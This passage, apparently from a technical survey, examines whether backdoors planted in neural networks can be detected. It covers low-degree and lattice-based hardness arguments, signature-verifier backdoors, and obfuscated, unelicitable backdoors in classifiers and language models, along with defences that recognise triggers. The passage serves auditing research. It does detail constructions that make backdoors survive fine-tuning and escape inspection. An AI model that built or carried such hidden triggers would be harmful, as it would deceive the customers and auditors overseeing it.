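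The boundary between natural and artificial problems is not sharp, however. *Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery* (Jia and Vijayaraghavan, 2026) starts from a well-studied problem in which a fraction of the samples lie in a low-dimensional space. In its simplest case, clean samples are normally distributed vectors whose overall scale varies at random, and the planted samples, a small fraction of the total, are exactly zero. With 10,000 dimensions and about 920 samples, 1% of them zero, an auditor would expect to find about nine zero vectors by inspection. If someone moves every sample slightly, measuring the samples' lengths still reveals the cluster near zero. Low-degree averages hardly detect it, and the low-degree advantage stays bounded up to a degree that grows as a power of the dimension. The example lies outside Hopkins's conditions because the coordinates of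 a clean sample share a scale and so are not independent.

*Expanders Meet Reed-Muller* (2026) gives another example: a family of noisy equations modulo 2 that a polynomial-time algorithm can handle, although low-degree bounds suggest exponential time. This family lacks the required symmetry.

In some settings, a vanishing low-degree advantage proves that no test of any kind can detect the planting once noise is added. *Rigorous Implications of the Low-Degree Heuristic* shows this for lists of bits whose planted distribution stays the same under every reordering, provided the advantage vanishes up to a degree of order log n. Chen and Li prove a similar theorem for detecting a randomly placed copy of a fixed subgraph in a sparse random graph, where each vertex has c edges on average and c is constant. When c is at most 1, a vanishing advantage at degrees well above log n again implies that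 no test works after noise. When c is above 1, they also require the subgraph to be fairly tree-like, so that they can cut it into small pieces that share few vertices. The low-degree bound controls each piece, and the noise offsets the loss from joining the pieces.

These theorems are rigorous, but they apply where detection is impossible even with unlimited computation, so they do not confirm any statistical-computational gap. For large c, Chen and Li also construct subgraphs that remain statistically detectable after noise, although the advantage vanishes at degree (log n)². In such cases, where a gap is possible, the reason to trust the method is still its track record.

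### A hider who chooses the structure

A backdoor designer can pick any structure, natural or not, that lets a key activate the backdoor, and would have good reason to pick one that defeats the standard tests. Buhai and colleagues recommend "significant caution" in applying low-degree bounds to new problems, such as those from cryptography, where nobody has yet spent decades looking for algorithms. A newly designed backdoor hasn't had that scrutiny either, so the same caution applies.

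Mao's construction shows how the designer's freedom can backfire. In one version, the entries are normally distributed and the hidden graph determines only their signs. In a table of weights built this way, the entries in every small set would be exactly independent and normal, so every low-degree test would fail. The rank test, applied to the signs, would expose the table almost at once. Mao's pattern does not activate anything, so it is not itself a backdoor. But it shows that a pattern can be provably hidden from all low-degree tests and still be easy to detect, even in noisy weights with the right distribution.

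In all these counterexamples, low-degree polynomials fail but another fast test succeeds. The counterexamples therefore weaken a designer's claim that a backdoor is undetectable. They do not affect an auditor's positive results, because if a constant-degree polynomial strongly separates planted models from clean ones, the auditor can compute it and use it as a test.

How strongly a low-degree bound supports hardness thus depends on the backdoor. Detecting a sparse spike is a long-studied problem, and its low-degree bounds agree with the best known algorithms, so they are reasonable evidence wherever they apply. For the periodic pattern, the calculation gives almost the same answer for perfectly sharp bands, which are easy to find, and slightly blurred ones, which are apparently hard to find. The argument for hardness therefore has to rest on the reduction from lattice problems.

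## Reductions and the assumptions they rest on

A fast detector for the backdoor in random Fourier features could be used to solve CLWE quickly, so detecting the backdoor is hard provided that CLWE is hard. The case for CLWE's hardness is a further reduction from lattice problems that cryptographers have attacked for decades. For the sparse spike, the corresponding reduction is from planted clique.

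### Matching whole distributions

Most textbook reductions preserve only a yes-or-no answer. 3-SAT, for example, is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause of a formula whose clauses each offer three alternatives. It can be reduced to finding a clique in a graph that has three vertices for each clause, one per alternative, and an edge between any two vertices from different clauses that don't contradict each other. A formula with 100 clauses is satisfiable exactly when this graph has a clique of 100 vertices. But the graph is very different from a random one, since it contains almost every possible edge between clauses and none within them. A detector that works on random graphs may give any answer on this one, so it would not help with 3-SAT.

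An average-case reduction has to preserve distributions. It is a fast randomised procedure that turns samples from one problem's null distribution into samples from another's null distribution, and planted samples into planted samples. The procedure does not know which kind it has received, so the same steps must work for both. Let δ₀ and δ₁ be the total variation distances between the samples it produces and the samples it should produce, in the null and planted cases. If a test has distinguishing advantage a on the second problem, then running the reduction and then the test has an advantage of at least

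a − δ₀ − δ₁

on the first. A detector with an advantage of 0.85 and a reduction with two errors of 0.01 would give an advantage of 0.83.

### From a hidden clique to a sparse spike

The reduction turns a graph into a table of weights by splitting its vertices at random into two equal groups, one for the m rows and one for the columns. An entry is +1 if its row vertex and column vertex share an edge, and −1 otherwise. In a clean graph, the entries are independent coin flips. A planted clique with k members in each group produces a hidden k-by-k block of +1s.

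Berthet and Rigollet's 2013 reduction multiplies each row by a random sign. The entries that were coin flips still are, but each of the k clique rows now has variance k instead of 1 along the direction v, which has equal entries on the k clique columns. The average variance along v over all m rows is therefore about 1 + k²/m. The table still consists of +1s and −1s, and only k of its rows contain the signal, so the hardness result applies to tests that must work for a broad class of distributions. It does not cover an auditor who knows that honest weights are normally distributed and needs a test only for those.

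Brennan and Bresler, working with Wasim Huleihel, showed in 2018 how to produce normally distributed rows. Write φ for the standard normal density. The reduction replaces each +1 by a normal number with mean μ, and each −1 by a number with density 2φ(x) − φ(x − μ). An even mixture of the two is exactly standard normal, so coin flips become pure Gaussian noise, while the hidden block becomes noise with mean μ. The second density turns negative far out in the tail, and cutting it off there causes a small error in every entry. Finally, a random rotation mixes the rows. It leaves Gaussian noise unchanged and spreads the block's signal over all m rows, so that each row becomes ordinary noise plus a random multiple of v. This is the spiked distribution of the backdoor, with strength

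θ = μ²k²/m.

The reduction loses strength in two places. First, μ has to shrink slowly as the table grows, to keep the errors in all its entries small. Second, the factor k²/m is too low for sparse spikes. With k = 10 and m = 10,000 it is 0.01, whereas the fast tests need θ of order k/√m, which is 0.1. The reduction doesn't show whether spikes between these values are easy or hard to detect.

Brennan and Bresler's 2019 reduction closes that range. Wein describes the region where exhaustive search succeeds but researchers know no fast algorithm: for d and m of order n, k = n^a and θ = n^b, it is

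(a − 1)/2 < b < min(0, a − ½).

The 2019 reduction shows that this whole region is hard if planted clique is hard, ignoring factors smaller than any power of n. Brennan and Bresler also prove that a weaker assumption is enough for very sparse spikes. Even if someone found a fast algorithm for cliques larger than n^0.3, the fast tests for sparse PCA would still be essentially the best possible for k below n^0.1, as long as smaller cliques stayed hard.

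These reductions cannot provide cryptographic undetectability, because their guarantee is at best as strong as planted clique's, and counting edges always gives a fast test some advantage there.

### From the hardest lattices to a periodic pattern

A lattice is the set of all whole-number combinations of n given vectors in n-dimensional space. Finding a nonzero lattice vector whose length is within a polynomial factor of the shortest appears to be hard. LLL, the standard fast algorithm, guarantees only an exponential factor.

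Bruna and colleagues prove that a fast CLWE solver would give a fast quantum algorithm for such problems on every lattice, including the hardest. They adapt a method that Regev introduced for LWE in 2005:

1. Draw lattice points from a very wide bell-shaped distribution, which is easy for any lattice.
2. Use these points and the CLWE solver to find the nearest point to a given target in the dual lattice. The dual lattice consists of the vectors whose inner product with every lattice point is a whole number.
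3. Use a quantum computation to turn this ability into samples from a narrower distribution over the original lattice.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the sampled points are short enough.

The periodic pattern appears in step 2. Suppose the target is t = u + w, where u is the dual point and w is the unknown offset. For any lattice point y, y·u is an integer, so y·t and y·w have the same fractional part. Adding a little noise to the lattice points makes their distribution continuous, and the pairs (y, y·t) then have the form of CLWE samples with w as the secret direction. The reduction can compute these pairs without knowing w. It then shifts t slightly and uses the change in how often the solver answers "planted" to locate u.

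The dimension n stays the same. The result requires γ, which sets how closely the bands are packed, to be at least 2√n, and the ratio of γ to the noise β to grow at most polynomially. Step 3 needs a quantum computer even if the CLWE solver is an ordinary program, so the lattice problems must be hard for quantum computers too.

Gupte and colleagues found a reduction without the quantum step. It starts from LWE, where each sample contains a random vector a, here rescaled so that its entries lie between 0 and 1, and a number b. In the planted case, b is the fractional part of a·s plus a small error, for a secret vector s of whole numbers. In the null case, b is random. After smoothing out the gaps between the possible values of a, the reduction replaces each entry of a with a normally distributed number that has the same fractional part, giving a new vector y. Since s consists of whole numbers,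 y·s and a·s have the same fractional part, so b has the same relation to y as it had to a. If b was random, it remains random. The reduction therefore preserves whether a sample is planted or null, and it does so without knowing s.

This works only if the fractional part of a normally distributed number is almost uniform. At a standard deviation of 1, the density of the fractional part already varies by only about five parts in a billion. Rescaling y to unit variance multiplies the secret by y's original standard deviation, so a short LWE secret gives a small γ and a short trigger.

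The classical proof that LWE is hard loses dimension at an earlier step in the chain of reductions. For LWE in n dimensions with a modulus polynomial in n, the proof relies on the hardness of lattice problems in only about √n dimensions. When n = 10,000, those lattices have about 100 dimensions, and researchers have already found the shortest vectors of larger lattices.

### Comparing the assumptions

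| | Planted clique | General lattice problems |
|---|---|---|
| Instances assumed hard | Typical random graphs | The hardest lattices |
| Best known attack | n^(O(log n)) steps | Exponential in n, or nearly so |
| Advantage left to fast tests | Small but measurable | Negligible |
| Backdoor that relies on it | Sparse spike | Periodic pattern |

A lattice reduction can create as many fresh CLWE samples as it needs from one lattice. A detector with an advantage of 0.001 would therefore be enough to solve lattice problems, because the reduction could run it several million times and count the answers. Every advantage larger than an inverse power of n can be amplified this way, so if lattice problems are hard, the advantage must be negligible. A planted clique instance, however, is a single graph, and nobody knows how to turn it into many independent graphs that hide cliques of the same relative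 size.

The running times of the known attacks also grow at different rates. An algorithm that takes n^(log₂ n) steps needs about 10⁵³ of them when n is 10,000, and n has to rise to about 450,000 to square that number. For an attack that takes exponential time, doubling the dimension squares the number of steps.

If a fast algorithm for planted clique were found, detecting a sparse spike might still be hard, because the reduction only goes from planted clique to spike detection. The reduction would no longer be evidence that spike detection is hard, but the low-degree bounds would remain. Wein attributes the popularity of planted clique largely to its connections with other problems, since a surprising algorithm for any of them would also give one for planted clique.

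### A layer of width 512

All these results describe what happens as n grows. Wein notes that statements such as "k is far below √n" may ignore powers of log n. With n = 512, the square of log n is about 39 and √n is about 23, so the ignored factor can be larger than the threshold.

In a graph with 512 vertices, a planted clique of 20 is larger than the cliques that arise by chance, which reach only about 13 or 14 vertices, but smaller than √n. An ordinary computer can still find it by trying every group of four vertices, since there are only 2.8 billion of them. When all four belong to the clique, their shared neighbours are the other 16 members and about 31 outsiders, few enough to check directly.

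The sparse spike leaves almost as little room. The table assumes 512 inputs, 512 neurons and a spike of strength 0.8, which gives a variance of 1.8 along the secret direction. The last column uses the same count as for the 10,000-input layer to show how high the variance along the best wrong pattern might rise because of noise.

| Affected inputs, k | Patterns to search | Variance that noise might reach |
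|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 × 10¹² | 1.56 |
| 10 | 2 × 10²³ | 1.79 |
| 23 | 2 × 10⁴⁶ | 2.21 |

With five affected inputs, a workstation could find the spike by exhaustive search. With 23, the search would take too much computation, and it might fail anyway because noise could produce a stronger pattern than the spike. Only a few values of k, the number of affected inputs, lie between these cases. For those values, which are around 8, an auditor could shorten the search by starting with the inputs that have the highest variances.

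Even with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 neurons, the reduction with the random rotation gives no useful guarantee. The table has 10⁸ entries, and keeping their combined error near 1% limits μ to about 0.12. The source graph has 20,000 vertices. If we take the constant in Kunisky and Mao's fast algorithm at face value, it finds cliques of 47 or more, so a hard clique has at most 23 members in each group. The resulting spike has a strength of about 0.0008, while exhaustive search needs a strength of roughly 0.29, by the same count as in the table above. The reduction therefore covers only spikes that no test could find.

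The lattice results weaken similarly when the key is sparse. For a key with √512 nonzero entries, the lattice in the proof that Goldwasser and colleagues use has only 23 dimensions. Gupte and colleagues also take into account that the positions of the nonzero entries are secret, but the key must then contain at least as much randomness as the LWE secret it replaces. There are about 2¹⁵⁵ keys with 23 nonzero entries of equal size. At 12 bits per coordinate, roughly what the encryption standard ML-KEM uses for its modulus, this is enough randomness for LWE in 13 dimensions. A key with 100 nonzero entries in a layer with 10,000 inputs has enough for about 75 dimensions, whereas ML-KEM's smallest version uses 512.

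A trainer could use all 512 inputs for the key, which would then have length 45 and change every input. The dimension would match ML-KEM's, but the security might not. Cryptographers choose parameters by estimating how much computation the best attack would need at a specific dimension, modulus and noise level. A trainer who wanted the same confidence would need such an estimate for the backdoor's band width and number of neurons.

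### The 2026 refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) held that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps on some formulas with n variables, for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026, and Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. Lance Fortnow explains OpenAI's result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog he writes with Bill Gasarch. For clauses of any fixed length, the algorithm takes

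2^(O(n log log n / √(log n)))

steps, apart from a factor polynomial in the size of the formula. The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, which is enough to refute the hypothesis.

Theorists had used ETH to prove a lower bound for the ordinary clique problem, in which the graph can be any graph. If ETH were true, finding a clique of size k would take about n^k steps in the worst case, up to a constant factor in the exponent. That proof no longer supports the bound, but Computational Complexity points out that the bound may still be true. Its *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (December 2026) reported that nobody knows a significantly faster way to find a large clique in an arbitrary graph than trying all groups of that size, and that P versus NP remains open.

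The hardness of planted clique is a conjecture separate from ETH, as it was before October. There is no known reduction from 3-SAT to planted clique, and the textbook reduction from 3-SAT to ordinary clique produces graphs that are far from random.

The new algorithm could still threaten the conjecture if it detected planted cliques quickly. The obvious way to use it is to write the search for a clique as a formula with at least one variable per vertex. For 10,000 vertices, ignoring constants, this would take around 2⁷³⁰⁰ steps, compared with about 2¹⁷⁷ (10⁵³) for the old search.

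A more compact formula would identify about log₂ n clique members by log₂ n bits each, and so use about (log₂ n)² variables. Each clause that excludes a missing edge would then involve about 2 log₂ n variables, but the algorithm requires clauses of fixed length, and splitting long clauses adds many new variables. Even if this could be avoided, the running time would still be more than polynomial, because the exponent would have to fall from about (log n)² to log n, and the algorithm saves much less. Computational Complexity describes the same obstacle for other problems, such as the travelling salesman problem, where the algorithm brings nothing new because the translation into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

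The algorithm may not even help with 3-SAT in practice. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicts that it will never beat conflict-driven clause learning, the method that practical solvers use.

AI systems have solved many long-standing problems and could also find a better algorithm for planted clique. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of work by an unreleased OpenAI model, lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science as of 7 October. They include the Unique Games Conjecture and a faster algorithm for Subset Sum, but no heading mentions planted clique. This absence is weak evidence that the problem is hard, since the catalogue does not list failed attempts.

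### The 2026 attacks on lattices

In November 2026, Anthropic reported a quantum algorithm for certain structured lattices. If a vector in such a lattice is read as the coefficients of a polynomial, shifting them by one place and flipping the sign of the one that wraps around gives another vector in the lattice. Module lattices combine several blocks with this symmetry. They make encryption more efficient, and the US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA use them.

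The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, examined the results in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). CIRG reports that the algorithm takes n^(O(log n)) steps for blocks of size n when the number of blocks is fixed. This is the same kind of running time as the search for a planted clique. Anthropic found no improved quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no improved classical attack on mainstream systems of either kind. CIRG adds that other results in the collection strengthen the theoretical foundation of unstructured lattice cryptography.

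The attack does not apply to the backdoors described so far, because the trainer draws each neuron's weights independently and so creates no shift symmetry. The reduction of Bruna and colleagues also starts from an arbitrary lattice, so a fast detector would yield a quantum algorithm for the hardest lattices. Those can still be hard even if one special family of lattices is easier. The same holds for the near-zero direction of Bogdanov and colleagues, who base the difficulty of finding their key on the worst-case lattice problems behind LWE. An attack on those problems would make the key easier to find, but would not help anyone detect that a trainer had planted it.

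A quantum attack on general lattices would undermine Bruna and colleagues' proof that CLWE is hard, even against auditors with ordinary computers, because the proof turns any detector into a quantum algorithm. Gupte and colleagues' classical reduction would still rule out fast classical tests, as long as lattice problems stayed hard for classical computers.

The attack also shows that an asymptotic speed-up may not break a system in practice, just as an asymptotic hardness result may not protect one. CIRG estimates that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against the smallest versions of the standards. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the speed-up appears only for extremely large blocks, while standardised schemes use blocks of 256, 512 or 1,024.

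Some classical attacks have improved too. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) presents one that ChatGPT, prompted by the cryptographer Nigel Smart, derived from the refutation of ETH. The attack assumes the theorem behind the new 3-SAT algorithm and applies mainly to structured LWE. Its bound is subexponential if the logarithm of the number of possible error values grows more slowly than √(log n). The document mentions extensions to unstructured LWE but claims no practical attack.

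Hu (2026), in *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples*, gives an algorithm for unstructured LWE that takes 2^(Θ(n/ln ln n)) steps. Since ln ln n is about 2.2 when n is 10,000, this is close to exponential and far from polynomial. The algorithm applies when the modulus is polynomial in n and the errors are smaller than any power of n, or when the errors are polynomial and the modulus is larger than any polynomial. It does not cover the case where both are polynomial, which the standard worst-case proof for LWE allows.

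Confidence in lattice problems still depends on how thoroughly people have searched for attacks. *How hard have we looked?* (Green, 2026), an AI-conducted analysis overseen by the cryptographer Matthew Green, estimates from published research that lattice problems have received about 1.7 times as many research years as the elliptic-curve problem that protects much of today's internet traffic (1.3 to 2.6 times, depending on the counting method). Lattice problems overtook the elliptic-curve problem only recently, and the estimate leaves out classified work.

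## Backdoors hidden by signatures and obfuscated circuits

The backdoors described so far hide a statistical pattern in random weights, so they work only in networks that keep those weights. A trainer can instead add a computation that checks the input for a secret code and overrides the normal answer when the code is there. This works with any classifier, however it was trained. Digital signatures stop an auditor from working out the code, and program obfuscation can hide this check.

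### From a checksum to a signature

Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a version of the backdoor that uses no cryptography. The trainer divides the input's coordinates into n groups and picks a secret bit for each group. An input passes the check if, in every group, the parity of the number of non-negative entries matches the secret bit. A given input passes with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Someone who knows the secret bits can make any input pass by flipping the sign of at most one entry per group, and the sign of one further entry determines which answer the network gives. With 10,000 coordinates and n = 128, changing 129 entries is always enough, and ordinary data practically never pass.

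The secret bits are part of the network, so anyone who reads them can use the backdoor. A digital signature scheme removes this weakness by using two keys. The owner of the secret signing key can produce a signature for any message, and anyone with the public verification key can check it. Nobody can feasibly forge a signature without the signing key.

The trainer splits each input into three parts: a long part w, a single bit y, and a final block σ with as many bits as a signature. If h is the clean classifier, the backdoored one is

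h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

To activate the backdoor, the owner of the signing key sets y to the desired answer, signs (w, y) and writes the signature into σ. With 512-bit signatures, this changes at most 513 bits of the input. A photograph has room for these bits, but a loan application with five short fields would not.

The clean and backdoored classifiers differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature. Suppose a test that can only query the model distinguishes them with advantage a. The test can tell them apart only by submitting a validly signed input, so it must do this with probability at least a. A forger could then run the test on the clean classifier, check every query with the verification key, and output any valid signature it finds. The forger would succeed with probability at least a, so a must be negligible if the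 signature scheme is secure.

Reading the weights does not make the search easier, because they contain the clean classifier and the verification key, and signatures are supposed to be unforgeable even by someone who has both. The backdoor is also non-replicable. Each triggered input is a signed message, and the standard definition of signature security already lets a forger collect signatures on many chosen messages before trying to produce a new one.

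The only assumption is that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Nearly all of modern cryptography depends on them.

### Signatures in image classifiers

Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra built the signature backdoor for image classifiers in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025). The attacker hides a short message and its signature in the lowest bits of the pixel values. A decoder extracts them, and a verifier replaces the classifier's answer with a wrong one if the signature is valid.

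| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the clean model | 92.26% | 80.11% |
| Backdoored model, code in the wrong place | 92.29% | 80.11% |
| Backdoored model, valid code | 0.80% | 1.03% |

The attack works only on pictures large enough to hold the signature. Ed25519, a common scheme based on elliptic curves, has 512-bit signatures, which fit into the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 picture. Dilithium2, a lattice-based scheme designed to resist quantum computers, has 19,360-bit signatures, so Ngo and colleagues could use it only on the larger ImageNet pictures. Extracting and checking such a signature took up to 25.8 times as long as classifying the picture with ResNet-18, the smallest network they timed. This ratio was lower for larger networks. The program does this for every picture, so a customer who timed its responses might become suspicious, although the formal definition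 of black-box undetectability covers only the answers.

This version also gives up some of the 2022 design's protection against reused signatures. In the 2022 design, the signature covers the rest of the input, so it is useless on any other input. The signature in this version covers only a text chosen by the attacker and the picture's correct label, so someone who obtained one triggered picture could copy its hidden bits into other pictures, and the verifier would accept them.

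The verifier is a separate program running beside the network, so the attack is hidden only from customers who never receive the files. Ngo and colleagues list this as a limitation of the method.

### Backdoors that nobody can elicit

A trainer can also write the signature verifier into the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues show that any signature scheme can be rearranged so that verification is many small checks followed by one large AND, which a network can compute in a fixed number of layers. Four layers are enough for certain lattice-based signatures. They expect these networks to look more like trained ones but could not prove that the verifier is hidden.

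Further training may not remove the backdoor. The large AND never fires on ordinary inputs, and if its neuron uses ReLU, the gradient through it is zero. Gradient descent then leaves the verifier's weights unchanged while the rest of the network trains normally. Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a way to freeze a whole network by taking a majority vote of three copies. Changing any single weight affects at most one copy, so it never changes the vote, and every gradient is zero. A customer who tried to fine-tune such a network would quickly notice that training had no effect.

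*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) describes a related design for language models that Draguns and colleagues published in 2024. The design compiles cryptographic functions into modules of transformer weights. The backdoor is unelicitable, meaning that no polynomial-time search can find an input that activates it, even with full access to the weights. But the design is not fully white-box undetectable, so an auditor may still be able to tell that something has been added.

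Developers often look for bad behaviour by searching for prompts that produce it. Such a search has no realistic chance of triggering an unelicitable backdoor, and guiding it with the model's internal values instead of only its answers does not help.

### Hiding the check itself

An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is hard to understand. Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) makes part of this idea precise. If two circuits built from AND, OR and NOT gates have the same size and give the same output on every input, no fast test can determine which one was obfuscated.

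The definition of iO covers only circuits that agree on every input, and a backdoored model differs from the clean one on every triggered input. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues therefore considered iO too weak to provide white-box undetectability. Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues avoid this problem in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) by assuming that honest vendors also obfuscate their models and by using a pseudorandom generator to connect the honest model to the planted one.

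A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no fast test can distinguish from a truly random one. Suppose it turns 128 bits into 256. The proof compares three circuits, all of them obfuscated:

1. The honest circuit has no backdoor.
2. The intermediate circuit contains a random 256-bit string r. It switches to the malicious behaviour if part of the input is a seed from which the generator produces r.
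3. The planted circuit is the same, except that the trainer picks a seed s and sets r to the generator's output for s.

There are only 2¹²⁸ seeds but 2²⁵⁶ possible strings, so a random r has a matching seed with probability at most 2⁻¹²⁸. Almost certainly, then, no input can trigger the switch in the intermediate circuit, and the circuit does exactly what the honest one does. By the definition of iO, no fast test can then distinguish the obfuscated versions of these two circuits. The intermediate and planted circuits differ only in whether r is random or pseudorandom, which no fast test can detect either. A fast test's advantage in distinguishing the honest circuit from the planted one is therefore at most 2⁻¹²⁸ plus its negligible advantages in these two comparisons.

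Kalavasis and colleagues explain why the generator could not be replaced by a hard puzzle such as 3-SAT, with a satisfiable formula embedded in planted models and an unsatisfiable one in honest models. 3-SAT is known to be hard only in the worst case, and for any fixed satisfiable formula there is a trivial fast test with the solution written into it. A generator instead supplies a new random puzzle for every model.

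If the seed alone activated the backdoor, anyone who learned it from one backdoored input could reuse it in others. The construction for classifiers therefore also requires a valid signature of the input's high-order digits, and the trainer hides both the seed and the signature in the low-order digits. This makes the backdoor non-replicable as well as white-box undetectable. The 2022 paper had left open whether a backdoor could have both properties.

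The backdoor is also unelicitable. The honest circuit has no triggered inputs, so anyone who could find one for the planted circuit could use it to tell the two circuits apart. This argument fails for the random-feature networks in the earlier sections because honest models there also have adversarial inputs.

### Language models

Text has no low-order digits in which to hide a seed, so Kalavasis and colleagues assume that the attacker has a steganographic function, which hides a string of bits in a prompt without changing its apparent meaning. A matching function reads the bits back. In their example, a common typo in a given word stands for 1 and the correct spelling for 0. At one bit per word, a 128-bit seed would need at least 128 suitable words in the prompt.

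The delivered circuit contains two language models. It runs the malicious one if the hidden bits are the right seed, and the honest one otherwise. After obfuscation, no fast test can distinguish this circuit from the obfuscated honest model. The construction leaves out the signature, so one triggered prompt reveals the seed to anyone who knows how to decode it. Kalavasis and colleagues leave non-replicable backdoors for language models as an open problem.

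### An unusual kind of honest model

The theorem compares the planted model with an obfuscated honest model. Bogdanov and colleagues object that such honest models are contrived. An auditor who expects ordinary trained weights would notice the difference at once, because the vendor has to convert the trained network into a circuit, obfuscate the circuit and convert the result back into a network. This network multiplies small differences by very large powers of two to read the binary digits of its inputs. The proof's parameters give each input number enough low-order digits to hold the entire seed and signature. A 128-bit seed and a 512-bit signature need at least 640 binary digits, whereas standard double precision keeps 53. Spreading the seed and signature over many inputs would reduce the digits needed in each, but the network would still look like a compiled circuit.

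Because the two circuits must be the same size, honest vendors would also have to pad their circuits with enough idle gates to fit a backdoor. For the language-model construction, the padding would have to fit a second language model.

Kalavasis and colleagues reply that honest vendors have a reason to obfuscate. Obfuscation could let a vendor hand over a model without revealing its design or giving attackers the weights, from which they might extract training data. Software companies similarly ship compiled programs without the source code. If vendors routinely obfuscated their models, obfuscation would no longer be a warning sign.

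The computation required rules that out for now. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) says that iO "remains far from practical". It replaces one slow step of earlier schemes with matrix multiplications, which it estimates makes that step at least 2¹¹⁸ times faster. The step then accounts for less than 10⁻³¹ per cent of the total time needed to run an obfuscated program once. If the step took only a nanosecond, the whole run would take more than 10²⁴ seconds, over two million times the age of the universe. The project's roadmap, PSE's *Machina iO*, is marked as 10% complete. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical and ask whether heuristic obfuscation, which needs less computation, might work in practice, though the proof would not cover it.

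### What the obfuscation assumes

For years, every proposed iO scheme relied on heuristics or on freshly invented assumptions. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, gave the first construction from four assumptions that cryptographers already considered plausible:

- LWE is hard.
- Learning parity with noise (LPN) is hard. This problem resembles LWE, but a few of the equations are completely wrong instead of all being slightly off.
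- There is a pseudorandom generator in which each output bit depends on only a fixed number of seed bits.
- A problem in bilinear groups, which cryptographers build from elliptic curves, is hard.

Jain, Lin and Sahai (2021) dropped LWE from the list and used a different problem in bilinear groups. Ragavan, in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Bilinear Maps and LPN Variants*, replaced the generator with a second form of LPN.

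These assumptions are stronger than the usual ones because they require subexponential hardness, meaning that even attacks taking 2^(n^ε) steps must fail, for some small ε above zero. The 3-SAT algorithm of October 2026 is relevant to the generator because each output bit gives a short constraint on the seed. But the exponent in its running time is only slightly smaller than n, far above n^ε, so the algorithm does not refute the assumption.

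All three versions need bilinear groups, which a large quantum computer could break. For this reason, Cini, Lai and Woo (2025), in *Lattice-based Obfuscation from NTRU and Equivocal LWE*, describe the constructions from well-founded assumptions as insecure against quantum attackers. Lattice-based alternatives exist, but Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025), in *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete*, report that all of them depend on new, non-standard assumptions, many of which are known to be false. Diamond iO, one of these alternatives, also introduces a new assumption. The evidence that an obfuscated backdoor is undetectable is therefore weaker than the evidence for the periodic pattern in random Fourier features, which relies on standard lattice problems. The difference is greater if the auditor might one day have a quantum computer.

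### What an interpretability researcher could find

Interpretability researchers study a network's weights and internal activity to work out how it computes its answers. They could learn much more from some of these designs than from others.

| Design | What the weights can reveal | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Checksum | The check and the secret code | Nothing, once someone finds the check |
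| Signature verifier | The check, the verification key and the effect of the override | Any input that activates it |
| Transformer design of Draguns and colleagues | Possibly the added modules | Any input that activates it |
| Obfuscated circuit | That someone has obfuscated the model | Whether it has a backdoor, and any input that activates it |

Eggen and colleagues think the signature verifier is easy to find by inspection. This is plausible when the verifier is a separate block beside a small classifier. In a language model with billions of weights, it could be a tiny part of the network, and the lack of a proof that it is hidden does not give researchers a way to find it. Its final neuron never fires on ordinary data, which is a clue, but trained ReLU networks often contain some dead neurons even without a backdoor.

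A researcher who found the verifier could trace and cut its connection to the output without seeing a triggered input. Proving bad intent might be harder, because Ngo and colleagues use the same kind of verifier for watermarks that show who owns a model and for restricting access to paying users. The researcher would therefore have to examine what the override does.

The theorem rules out any fast interpretability method that could reveal the backdoor in an obfuscated model, including methods not yet invented. But obfuscation also hides how models without backdoors work. If two networks compute the same function in different ways, they become indistinguishable once a vendor has converted them to circuits of equal size and obfuscated them. A customer who wants to know how a model reaches its answers would therefore have to refuse obfuscated models, even from a vendor known to be honest.

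## Recognising triggered inputs and removing backdoors without detection

A customer who cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor can still check each input as it arrives, or alter the model so that a backdoor would stop working. Such defences are especially important for the near-zero direction of Bogdanov and colleagues, which even unlimited computation does not reliably reveal.

### A game about a single input

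Christiano and colleagues define recognising a trigger as a game. The game uses a fixed class of functions that label each input 0 or 1, such as decision trees up to a certain size.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. Chance draws the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the class. It must differ from f at x*, but may differ on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.
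4. The defender receives either f with a fresh random input or f* with x*, each with probability ½, and must say which.

The defender sees the function's full description and can draw more inputs. Guessing wins half the time.

The attacker has to commit to f before seeing the trigger x*. Otherwise, the attacker could evade detection by removing an existing backdoor instead of planting one. For example, suppose each function outputs 1 on a single input and 0 everywhere else. An attacker who already knew x* could choose the f that outputs 1 at x*, then move the 1 to a random input to make f*. Either way, the defender would see a function with its 1 at a random input, along with an unrelated input, and could only guess.

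Because the trigger is random, the game also excludes some backdoors. In the bank example, a random applicant would approach Snoogle, which would then have to deliver a classifier that misclassifies that person's unaltered application. The game does not cover the signature backdoor, because its triggers are specially prepared inputs that almost never occur in ordinary data.

### What unlimited computation can achieve

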